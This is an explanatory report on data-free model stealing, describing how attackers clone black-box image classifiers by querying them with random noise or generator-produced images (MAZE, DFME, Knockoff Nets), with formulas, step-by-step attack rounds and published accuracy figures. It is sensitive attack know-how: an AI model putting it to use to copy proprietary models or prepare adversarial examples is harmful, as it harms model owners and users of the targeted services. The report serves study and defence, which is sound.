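# Data-free model stealing: how generative models copy a machine-learning model starting from random noise

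## What is data-free model stealing?

Data-free model stealing, also called data-free model extraction, is a way to copy a machine-learning model without seeing its internals or its training data. The attacker uses a program to generate artificial inputs, sends them to the model, and trains a second model to give the same outputs. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, are the most studied targets of model stealing. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) gathered 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, 47 of which dealt with image classifiers.

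### How the attack works

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft usually sell access to a model. The company keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send inputs to it, typically paying a fee per query. They get predictions back but never the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training that determine the model's answers.

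The attacker looks to the company like any other customer. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) breaks the attack into two steps. In the first, the attacker sends inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the model under attack, $T$, and stores each one with its output $y_i = T(x_i)$. The stored pairs form a labelled dataset, which ordinarily costs money to build. In the second, the attacker trains a model $C$ on those pairs until its outputs match those of $T$. This second step is routine supervised training, and nearly all the ingenuity goes into choosing the inputs for the first.

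Data-free model stealing works by querying the model, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a server. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes extraction through queries from theft of the model file. A stolen file contains the original weights, whereas a model built from the original's answers only approximates it, and how closely depends on which inputs the attacker sent.

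An attacker can copy a very simple model without training one. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked logistic regression, a model with one weight per input feature plus an offset. Its confidence score is a known function of a weighted sum, so for $d$ features, $d+1$ random queries give enough equations to solve for the $d$ weights and the offset. They trained a digit-recognition model in their own account on Amazon's service, then recovered an equivalent model with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Kariyappa and colleagues point out that equation-solving had worked on neural networks only when they had a single layer of 20 neurons. To copy bigger networks, attackers mostly train a model.

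### Why anyone would do it

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides attackers into those who want the model itself and those who want to attack it.

The first kind of attacker is after money. A customer who buys enough answers to build a copy no longer has to pay for more, and a competitor can sell a product without collecting the data or paying for the original training. Oliynyk and colleagues add that current law treats models as trade secrets, which lose their legal protection once they leak.

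The second kind uses the copy for reconnaissance. Many attacks on a classifier rely on adversarial examples, inputs with a small, deliberate change that causes a wrong answer. Attackers can find the right change efficiently using gradients, which measure how the output changes as each pixel changes. A remote service does not reveal its gradients, but an attacker can compute them on a local copy. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another with a different architecture, provided both do the same task. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a copy of a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and used it to craft adversarial examples. The hosted model misclassified 84.24% of them. Spam filters and malware detectors are obvious targets for this kind of attack.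 A copy may also help an attacker infer things about the people whose records were in the training data.

### Why data is the scarce resource

An attacker who already has suitable images needs few queries to copy a model. Jagielski and colleagues gave a simulated attacker all 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, but withheld the labels. Using a training method that also learns from unlabelled images, the attacker needed only 250 queries to produce a copy with 87.98% accuracy, against 95.75% for the original. Kariyappa and colleagues gave their attacker no images but allowed it 30 million queries, and its copy reached 89.85% on the same task. The comparison is rough because the original models and training methods differed, but those differences are unlikely to account for a 120,000-fold gap in queries.

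A stolen copy tends to be less accurate when the images used as queries are unlike the original model's training data. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used several other image collections to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. A sister collection of everyday photographs produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits no more than 37.2%. The researchers suspect that finding a good enough collection for a hard task may cost nearly as much as training from scratch. The most valuable models are often those whose owners hold data nobody else has, such as images of something rare.

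Jagielski and colleagues give a reason to worry less about data-free stealing: a thief who wants a model for private use presumably has inputs to run it on, and could use those as queries. This reason applies less well to a thief who plans to resell the copy or wants it only to prepare an attack.

### The terms

The *target model*, also called the victim or teacher, is the model under attack. The *clone*, also called the student or substitute, is the attacker's copy. *Black-box access* means that the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the target's weights, gradients or architecture. With white-box access, the attacker can see all three. The *query budget* is the largest number of inputs the attacker may send. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that an attack may need far fewer queries than its budget allows, a difference that published figures seldom show.

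Answers come in several forms. A classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a *logit*. It then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A *soft label* is the full list of probabilities. A *hard label* is only the name of the most likely class. Here is one invented answer, from a classifier with three classes, in each form:

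| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Soft label | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Hard label | "cat" | – | – |

The soft label shows that the picture looked somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a truck, which the hard label leaves out. Even the soft label doesn't reveal the exact logits, since adding 10 to every logit would leave all three probabilities unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues list real services that return something in between, such as the top class with its score or the few highest-scoring classes. Papernot and colleagues considered the hard-label case more realistic, because attackers more often have access to labels than to probabilities.

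### Two borrowed techniques

Training one network on another's answers was an established technique before attackers adopted it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress large models into small ones and called it *knowledge distillation*. A small student network learns to reproduce the soft labels of a large teacher. Those labels are informative even when the teacher is nearly certain. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set. When it also had to match the teacher's soft labels, it made 74, close to the teacher's own 67. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected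 one offset in the trained student, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A clone can therefore learn about a class that its queries never show, at least when the queries are real digits and the answers are soft labels. However, Hinton and his colleagues had the teacher's training data, which a data-free attacker lacks.

The other borrowed technique is the *generative adversarial network*, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way of producing realistic samples. It trains two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an artificial sample, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a given sample is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. Formally the two networks play

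$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ ranges over real samples. The first term is the trouble for a data-free attacker, who has no $x$. Truong and colleagues therefore keep the generator and the contest but drop the test for realism. In their attack the target and the clone together fill the discriminator's place, and training pushes the generator towards inputs on which the two disagree. One known failing of adversarial networks matters here as well: a generator can collapse, turning many different noise vectors into much the same output. For an attacker who pays by the query, that is money spent on asking one question over and over.

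### Three data settings

Kariyappa and colleagues divide attacks by what the attacker has to start from.

With *seed examples*, the attacker has a few real inputs from the target's data distribution. Papernot and colleagues suggest ten images of each digit for an attack on a digit classifier. Their method nudges each image in a direction that changes the clone's output, uses the target to label the result, and repeats with the enlarged set.

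With *surrogate data*, the attacker has real inputs from another dataset, probably a large public one. The best-known example is Knockoff Nets. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes its attacker as knowing nothing about the target's architecture or purpose, and sending it images from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

In the *data-free* setting the attacker has neither. Oliynyk and colleagues describe two meanings of the term in the literature. Under the looser one, which they use in their own tables, the clone must not train on real data but the generator may. The strict meaning allows no real data at any stage, which also rules out a generator that somebody else trained on real pictures. This report uses the strict meaning, but usage varies, and *DiMEx* (2026) applies the term to an attack with a pre-trained image generator. Even in the strict setting,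 the attacker needs to know the input size and format that the target accepts, and can usually work out the list of classes by sending queries and noting which labels come back.

### How to tell whether a copy is any good

*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the clone labels correctly. Since no one expects a copy of a mediocre model to be excellent, papers often give *normalised accuracy*, the clone's accuracy divided by the target's on the same test set. *Fidelity* ignores the correct labels and counts the share of test inputs on which clone and target give the same answer. The two can come apart. Suppose a target labels ten test images, gets the first eight right and the last two wrong, and three attackers each make a clone:

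| | Images the clone gets wrong | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone A | 9 and 10, with the same wrong answers as the target | 80% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Clone B | 1 and 2 | 80% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Clone C | none | 100% | 1.25 | 80% |

Clone C is the better choice for someone who wants a working product, but clone A is more useful to someone planning to attack the target, because it reproduces the target's mistakes.

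An attacker who trains a clone in the ordinary way probably cannot achieve perfect fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of one classifier of clothing images on the same labelled data, varying only the random choices made during training. The resulting models agreed on about 93.4% of test images and on only 60.2% of inputs made of uniform random noise. The experiment used a single dataset and a target with roughly 90% accuracy, so the limit will differ for other tasks, but fidelity in the low nineties does not by itself mean that an attack was poorly executed.

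*Transferability* is the share of adversarial examples, crafted to fool the clone, that also fool the target. It is the natural measure for reconnaissance, but it makes papers hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues found twelve papers that reported it, with maximum changes to the image ranging from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes fool models more easily, so a high score may be due more to the size of the change than to the clone.

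### The recurring datasets

Most target models are trained on one of six collections of small images. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, in ten classes. FashionMNIST has 70,000 pictures of fashion products in the same format, also in ten classes, so that it can serve as a drop-in replacement for MNIST (*Fashion-MNIST*, 2017). SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has colour photographs of digits, 32 pixels square, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing. GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) contains more than 50,000 pictures of road signs in 43 classes. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, divided equally among ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs but 100 classes, with 600 photographs in each.

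Researchers most often attack models trained on CIFAR-10. Oliynyk and colleagues counted 38 such papers, compared with 21 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, compared with 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph at the resolution Jagielski and colleagues used, 224 pixels square.

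## Why are random-noise queries not enough?

The simplest data-free attack has no generator. The attacker fills images with random pixel values, sends them to the target model and trains the clone on its outputs. This takes almost no effort to set up, and researchers often use it as a baseline for more elaborate attacks.

Kariyappa and colleagues drew each pixel independently from a uniform distribution. Their clones reached a normalised accuracy of 0.82 on SVHN, 0.41 on FashionMNIST, 0.19 on GTSRB and 0.11 on CIFAR-10, the last of which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Truong and colleagues used a normal distribution and found the same contrast between datasets. Two papers on knowledge distillation report similar tests on the researchers' own models: *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty, 2020) and *Discovering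 and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Raikwar and Mishra, 2022). The table gives each clone's accuracy, in per cent, on real test images.

| Target's task | Kariyappa and colleagues | Truong and colleagues | Nayak and colleagues | Raikwar and Mishra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | – | – | 81.6 | – |
| SVHN | 77.7 | 84.1 | – | 45.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 37.6 | – | 33.5 | – |
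| GTSRB | 18.6 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 12.4–13.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | – | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Differences in the networks and training methods probably explain the wide spread on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, no group got above 15% from plain noise, but Nayak and colleagues reached 47.5% when they rotated, rescaled, flipped and otherwise altered the noise images during training.

### How a target labels noise

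When Nayak and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 classifier 50,000 noise images, it put 49,971 of them in a single class and none in six of the ten classes. A clone that always predicted the most common class would agree with the target on 99.9% of these queries but would be only 10% accurate on real photographs. An attacker who measured only this agreement would wrongly think the attack was working.

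Random-noise queries are not enough partly because noise images are nearly identical in any property that depends on averages over large areas, even though they differ at almost every pixel. The average of $n$ independent pixel values, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For uniform noise between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is about 0.29, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average brightness of an image varies by only about 0.005 around 0.5, far less than in photographs.

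Raikwar and Mishra looked inside the network. Many image classifiers contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each neuron's activation $h$ with a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ recorded during training:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The recorded values suit photographs, but noise produces activations with a different mean and spread, so the rescaled values are wrong and the error carries into later layers. In a late layer of one CIFAR-10 classifier, most neurons had average activations close to zero, so they contributed little to the answer.

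They then made the target recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each batch of noise. The accuracy of a student with the target's architecture rose from 13.2% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10, and in a similar test on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 1.2% to 65.7%. Noise can therefore extract a lot from a network whose owner is willing to change how it runs, but an outside attacker cannot make that change. The student also needed real images to set its own normalisation values before it could classify them.

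A student model is less accurate when its training images leave out some classes, even if the images are real. Nayak and colleagues trained students on about 10,000 of the target's own CIFAR-10 training images and varied only how many classes those images came from. The students reached 19.6% accuracy with two classes, 46.1% with six and 71.2% with all ten.

### Why digits are easier

Truong and colleagues suggest that reading digits is a simpler task for a neural network, so a clone can learn the necessary internal features even from random inputs. They did not test this hypothesis. Raikwar and Mishra guess instead that noise shifts the activations of an SVHN classifier less than those of the other classifiers.

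Classifiers can label random noise very unevenly. When Nayak and colleagues sent 60,000 noise images to an MNIST classifier, it used all ten digit labels, but it gave one to almost half the images and another to only 233. A FashionMNIST classifier put 87% of the images in two classes and labelled none as "sneaker" or "ankle boot".

Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, found the same gap in an experiment that gave the attacker more advantages. The attacker knew the target's architecture and sent 600,000 images made only of black and white pixels. The share of white pixels ranged from 1% to 91%, so the images varied more than ordinary noise does. Training also gave extra weight to the classes that the target rarely predicted. The copy of an MNIST classifier reached 95.9% accuracy, against 99.0% for the original. On FashionMNIST the copy reached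 75.3%, against 92.2%. The target had classified only 12 of the 600,000 images as sneakers, and the copy mistook many sneakers and ankle boots for sandals.

One result from Roberts and colleagues doesn't fit the simple-task explanation. They also attacked a classifier for notMNIST, a set of greyscale letters in the same format as MNIST. The target spread its answers more evenly than in any of their other tests, assigning at least 3,950 noise images to every class. Yet the copy scored only 10.5%, compared with 88.6% for the original, and labelled most test images as the same letter. Covering every class is evidently not enough, and classifiers of printed characters are not always easy to copy. Roberts and colleagues propose measuring a dataset's complexity by the ratio of the two accuracies. It would then be circular to explain a successful theft by the simplicity of the task, unless a separate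 measure also showed that the task was simple.

### More noise, or better noise

An attacker might try to fix the imbalance by keeping only a fixed number of noise images per class. When Nayak and colleagues did this, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 70.2% on FashionMNIST but only from 14.4% to 31.3% on CIFAR-10. Also altering the balanced images during training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 67.4%. They could query their own model for free, but an attacker pays for every query, including those for discarded or altered images. One CIFAR-10 class appeared only once in 50,000 images, and at that rate collecting 5,000 examples of it would take about 250 million queries.

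Sending more of the same noise seems to help very little. In *IDeaL*, Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026) trained a student model to copy four teachers, all vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Increasing the number of noise images from 1,000 to a million raised the student's ImageNet accuracy only from 21.1% to 22.6%. This was easier than an attack, because the student could copy the teachers' internal features and the test added a final layer trained on real labelled photographs. Accuracy reached 64.7% when the noise was replaced with 1,000 "Dead Leaves" images, which consist of randomly placed overlapping shapes.

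Roberts and colleagues also found that structured noise helped. They compared several kinds of noise in a smaller test on MNIST, with about a tenth of the images and a fifth of the training passes. Uniform noise gave 11.7%, and independent black and white pixels in equal proportions gave 76.6%. The best result, 98.0%, came from the Ising model, a model from physics in which neighbouring pixels tend to take related values, so patches form. The ranking is some evidence that structure helps, but the figures depend heavily on the set-up. Nayak and colleagues got 81.6% from uniform noise on the same digits.

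### When the student starts from the teacher's weights

One well-known experiment seems to show that noise can carry much more information. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave an MNIST classifier three extra outputs unrelated to digits, then trained a student to match only those outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student classified over 50% of real digits correctly.

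Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using 60,000 images of uniform noise each time. No student was trained on images of digits or on any of the teacher's ten digit scores. The students averaged 55.3%, with individual runs between 26.3% and 76.0%.

The student started from the same random weights as the teacher had before its training, and the theory depends on this. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. Its extra outputs then change by roughly $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. A student at $\theta_0$ that reduces the squared gap takes a first step proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's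 own movement is

$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, even though it is matching outputs unrelated to digits. If the student starts elsewhere, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and the guarantee disappears.

This argument covers one small step, but Kitkana and Arora took measurements over a full training run. On about 78% of steps, the direction that brought the student closer to the extra outputs also improved its digit recognition, though the overlap between the two directions was tiny. When they removed the overlapping part from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. They did not run a student with different starting weights, so their experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't directly test how much sharing those weights matters.

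*Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) reports that noise had worked in earlier cases where the student's weights were already close to the teacher's, but that training a whole deep network from plain noise did not work.

An outside attacker normally can't see the target's weights, including the random ones it had before training. A target fine-tuned from a public model might be an exception, since the attacker could start from the same public weights. An ordinary classifier also has no extra outputs to match. The noise attacks on MNIST didn't need the two models to start from the same weights, because the attacker received the probabilities for the ten digits themselves.

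### Real images of the wrong things

Real photographs are usually much better queries than noise, even when they show the wrong things. Truong and colleagues ran their comparison of image collections on an SVHN target as well as the CIFAR-10 one. They used up to 50,000 distinct images from each collection, and the copies reached these accuracies, in per cent:

| Images used as queries | CIFAR-10 target (95.5) | SVHN target (96.2) |
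|---|---|---|
| The target's own dataset | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 96.0 |
| SVHN | 66.6 | – |
| SVHN, first five classes only | – | 96.1 |
| MNIST | 37.2 | 89.5 |
| Random noise | 10.0 | 84.1 |

CIFAR-100 is an unusually good substitute for CIFAR-10 because both came from the same larger collection of photographs. In the other results, photographs of animals and vehicles were enough to copy a classifier of house numbers (SVHN) almost perfectly, but house numbers worked poorly as queries for copying a classifier of animals and vehicles. The difficulty of the target's task must therefore matter as well as visual similarity. The SVHN clone also did well when its queries came from only five of the ten digit classes, whereas leaving out classes badly hurt Nayak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students.

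The number of images assigned to each class helps explain why unrelated photographs work better than noise. Nayak and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 classifier put photographs of house numbers in all ten classes, though very unevenly. Of 50,000 photographs, 27,073 went to one class and 23 to another.

Truong and colleagues also tried to vary the distance from the target's data gradually. They blended a CIFAR-10 image $x_t$ with a surrogate image $x_s$, pixel by pixel:

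$$x_{\text{in}} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

The attacker sends the original photograph at $\lambda = 0$ and only the surrogate at $\lambda = 1$. With both SVHN and MNIST as surrogates, the clone's accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose. This supports the idea that closeness to the training data matters on a hard task. But the photograph also grows fainter as $\lambda$ increases, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar content from the effect of a fainter photograph.

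Kariyappa and colleagues tested Knockoff Nets, the surrogate-data attack, against the same four targets as their noise baseline. CIFAR-10 photographs gave a normalised accuracy of 0.97 on SVHN and 0.92 on GTSRB, where noise had managed 0.19. CIFAR-100 gave 0.89 on CIFAR-10. The worst result was 0.52, from using handwritten digits to copy the FashionMNIST classifier. (Another passage in the paper gives 0.41 for this clone, but the reported accuracies, 47.26% and 91.04%, work out at 0.52.)

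The CIFAR-10 result looks low. With the same surrogate images, Truong and colleagues reached 0.98, and Frank and Davis reached 0.99 in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024) with a different target and heavier image processing. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore probably understate what an attacker with good surrogate data can do, which makes their data-free attack look better by comparison.

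Frank and Davis also tested synthetic images. They balanced 50,000 noise images across the target's classes as far as they could, then distorted and mixed them afresh on each of 400 training passes. The resulting CIFAR-10 student reached 69.2% accuracy, but an attacker copying the procedure would need about 20 million queries. Under the same procedure, abstract pictures drawn by small graphics programs gave 94.0%, close to the target's 95.5%. The gap was larger on a classifier of pet breeds, where the abstract pictures gave 72.6% and noise gave 3.4%. The abstract pictures had far more varied textures and shapes than the noise.

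## How does a generator learn which inputs to send?

Unlike noise and abstract pictures, which stay the same throughout an attack, a generator's images can change as the clone learns, moving towards those on which the clone and the target still give different answers. Researchers first trained generators this way to compress a large model without access to its training data.

### Distillation without data

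*Data-free distillation* is knowledge distillation without the teacher's training images. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, Micaelli and Storkey (2019) list reasons, such as privacy, why a model's training data is often unavailable. For example, Facebook trained its DeepFace network on four million confidential user images. Someone distilling a model this way still has the teacher's weights and can use them to calculate exact gradients, but an attacker with black-box access can't.

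Micaelli and Storkey trained a generator to produce images on which the student and teacher disagreed, while training the student to match the teacher on those images. Their small generator turned 100 random numbers into a picture using three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Each round updated the generator once and the student ten times. The ten updates brought the student close to the teacher on the current images, so the generator could raise the disagreement again only by producing different ones.

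The CIFAR-10 teacher was 94.73% accurate. A student with about a tenth as many weights reached 83.69%, while the same small network trained on the real labelled photographs reached 91.04%. On SVHN the student reached 94.06%, close to the 95.88% of a student distilled with all the real training images. Part of the students' training consisted of matching the teacher's internal activations, which an outside attacker wouldn't have access to. Without that part, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two percentage points on average.

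A second method from 2019, DFAD (data-free adversarial distillation), uses the same contest with a different loss. In a comparison in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting and Distribution Mismatch in Knowledge Distillation via Synthetic Data* (Binici, Pham and colleagues, 2021), DFAD's student reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while its teacher had 95.4%. The networks were larger than Micaelli and Storkey's, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the two methods' results.

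### The game and one round of it

Kariyappa and colleagues and Truong and colleagues adapted this design for model stealing. The target $T$ takes the teacher's place and the clone $C$ the student's, and the two networks under the attacker's control play

$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[L\big(T(G(z)),\, C(G(z))\big)\big]$$

$G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and $L$ is the disagreement loss, which is zero when the target's and clone's outputs agree. The attacker adjusts the clone to lower the average loss and the generator to raise it, while the target stays fixed.

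Micaelli and Storkey measured disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as did Kariyappa and colleagues. If the target gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and the clone gives $q_1, \dots, q_K$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the target gives an image the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the clone gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The divergence is 0.54. If training moves the clone to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.03, and the generator gains little by producing that image again.

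In MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, the attacker starts with a generator and a clone whose weights are random. One round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws 128 noise vectors.
2. The generator turns them into 128 images. Its last layer keeps every pixel value within the range that the target accepts.
3. The attacker sends the images to the target, runs them through the clone as well, and calculates the disagreement.
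4. The attacker changes the generator's weights to increase that disagreement, leaving the clone alone. This step needs a gradient that the target does not supply, so the attacker spends extra queries on estimating one.
5. With the generator now fixed, the attacker draws fresh noise, generates 128 new images, gets the target's answers, and changes the clone's weights to reduce the disagreement. The attacker does this five times and stores every image with its answer.
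6. The attacker picks ten batches at random from the store and trains the clone on them again, without contacting the target.

The rounds continue until the query budget runs out. Truong and colleagues use the same alternation, with one generator update to five clone updates, but leave out the last step. More generator updates per round would produce harder images, but the generator might move on before the clone had seen enough of them. Both attacks generate a new batch for every clone update, whereas Micaelli and Storkey's earlier procedure reused one batch ten times. New images carry more information, but each one uses up another query from the attacker's budget.

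The contest also counters the uneven labelling that makes random noise a poor source of queries. Suppose the generator starts by producing images that the target always labels "frog". After a few updates the clone labels them "frog" too, so the disagreement drops, and only images that the target labels differently can raise it again. Micaelli and Storkey found that their generator's images were spread almost evenly over the classes, although the loss had no term for this. They also tried adding terms that rewarded varied images, or images that the teacher classified confidently, but every such term lowered the student's accuracy.

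On the generator's images, the teacher gave its top class a probability of about 0.8 on average, while the student gave its top class only about 0.3. The images therefore lay close to the student's *decision boundaries*, where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another. In a simpler experiment without the generator, the researchers moved individual points around a plane that the teacher had divided into three classes. The points mostly travelled along the boundaries, and some later left them and reached isolated pockets of a class elsewhere.

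### Pictures of nothing

An ordinary generative adversarial network has a fixed goal because its real samples stay the same throughout training. Truong and colleagues describe their generator's goal as constantly changing, because the most useful images are those on which the clone and target models currently differ, and every update to the clone changes which images those are. The images don't have to look real. Micaelli and Storkey's generator began with coarse textures, then after about a tenth of the training run produced mostly fine, high-frequency patterns that mean little to a person. Truong and colleagues saw no resemblance to CIFAR-10 photographs in images from the end of their attack.

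The space of possible images is enormous, so the generator could spend the whole attack on images unrelated to photographs, and a clone trained on such patterns might not recognise a photograph of a horse. Micaelli and Storkey offer two reasons why this doesn't happen. First, the teacher's outputs on noise are so uniform that a student soon predicts them, which suggests that decision boundaries are sparse far from real images and leaves the generator little to exploit there. Second, although they accept that many of the generated images are adversarial examples, they cite earlier research in which classifiers trained only on the patterns behind adversarial examples still worked on real photographs. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rules out failure on a new task. The students' accuracy on real test images is stronger evidence.

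Micaelli and Storkey also tested how closely the student's decision boundaries matched the teacher's. They took real test images that both networks classified alike, changed each one step by step until the student moved it to another class, and compared the probabilities the two networks gave the new class along the way. The average gap was 0.09 on SVHN and 0.22 on CIFAR-10 for the student trained on generated images, compared with 0.64 and 0.68 for a student distilled from real images. The data-free student therefore matched the teacher's boundaries much better, even near real photographs. This is a risk for a target's owner because adversarial examples work by crossing a boundary, although the student in this test was trained with full access to the teacher.

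Binici and colleagues are less confident in rewarding disagreement alone, because the student may end up matching the teacher on images unlike the original data. Even if the generator produces realistic images, it moves away from them once the student has learned them. They therefore added rewards for images that the teacher classified confidently, that strongly activated its internal layers, and that were spread evenly over the classes. The evidence for these additions is mixed. On FashionMNIST their student reached 92.3%, against 70.0% for DFAD, but on CIFAR-10 it reached 91.3%, two points below DFAD. They ran the FashionMNIST comparison themselves with DFAD's published code, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

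The number of classes may be a bigger obstacle. Do, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* that a generator fed only with noise did not work well on large datasets such as ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They suspect the cause is the number of ways the student's answer can differ from the teacher's. If the teacher assigns an image to the first of three classes with near certainty, the generator can raise the loss by pushing the student towards the second class or the third. With 1,000 classes there are 999 wrong answers, and the generator may jump between them from one update to the next. To address this, they fed the generator a class label along with the noise and rewarded it when the teacher put the image in that class.

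Researchers also disagree about how sensitive the training is to its settings. Micaelli and Storkey halved and doubled most of their settings and saw no effect. Binici and colleagues, who tried more datasets and student architectures, found the results unstable and heavily dependent on the settings. Truong and colleagues saw signs of the same sensitivity in preliminary experiments, and their query budgets leave out the queries an attacker would use for tuning. An attacker with no real test images would also have trouble telling which settings were better.

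### Which measure of disagreement?

The generator learns from the gradient of the disagreement loss with respect to the image. If that gradient becomes tiny, the generator stops improving. Truong and colleagues argue that this happens with the KL divergence as the clone gets better, and use another measure. With $t_i$ for the target's logits and $c_i$ for the clone's, it is the sum of the absolute differences, or $\ell_1$ distance:

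$$L_{\ell_1}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} |t_i - c_i|$$

The argument compares the two gradients. For the $\ell_1$ distance,

$$\nabla_x L_{\ell_1} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(t_i - c_i)\,\big(\nabla_x t_i - \nabla_x c_i\big)$$

The sign is $+1$ or $-1$ however close the two logits are, unless they are exactly equal. For the KL divergence, differentiation gives

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( \nabla_x p_i \,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \nabla_x q_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i} \right)$$

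A further term, the sum of the $\nabla_x p_i$, has dropped out: probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. Now suppose that the clone is close to the target, and write $p_i = q_i(1 + \delta_i)$ with $\delta_i$ small. Since $\ln(1+\delta_i) \approx \delta_i$, and the gradients of the clone's probabilities also add up to zero,

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} \delta_i\,\big(\nabla_x p_i - \nabla_x q_i\big)$$

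Each term now contains a factor $\delta_i$ that shrinks as the clone improves. If the target gives a class 0.72 and the clone gives it 0.70, $\delta_i$ is about 0.03, while the corresponding factor in the $\ell_1$ gradient still has size 1. The softmax function can shrink the gradient further, because a small change in the logits never produces a larger change in the probabilities.

Truong and colleagues present this conclusion as a hypothesis. The differences in brackets may also shrink as the clone improves, and terms with opposite signs may cancel, so a proof would need further assumptions about the data and about how the clone approaches the target. When they measured the gradients during an attack, the KL gradient shrank considerably as the clone's accuracy rose, while the $\ell_1$ gradient shrank more slowly and by less.

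The choice of loss made a large difference to the accuracy of the stolen models. With the same budget of 20 million queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 88.1% accuracy with the $\ell_1$ distance and 76.7% with the KL divergence. On SVHN, with 2 million queries, the clone reached 95.2% and 84.7%, respectively. But the comparison changed the loss for both networks at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better images and how much from better training of the clone on those images.

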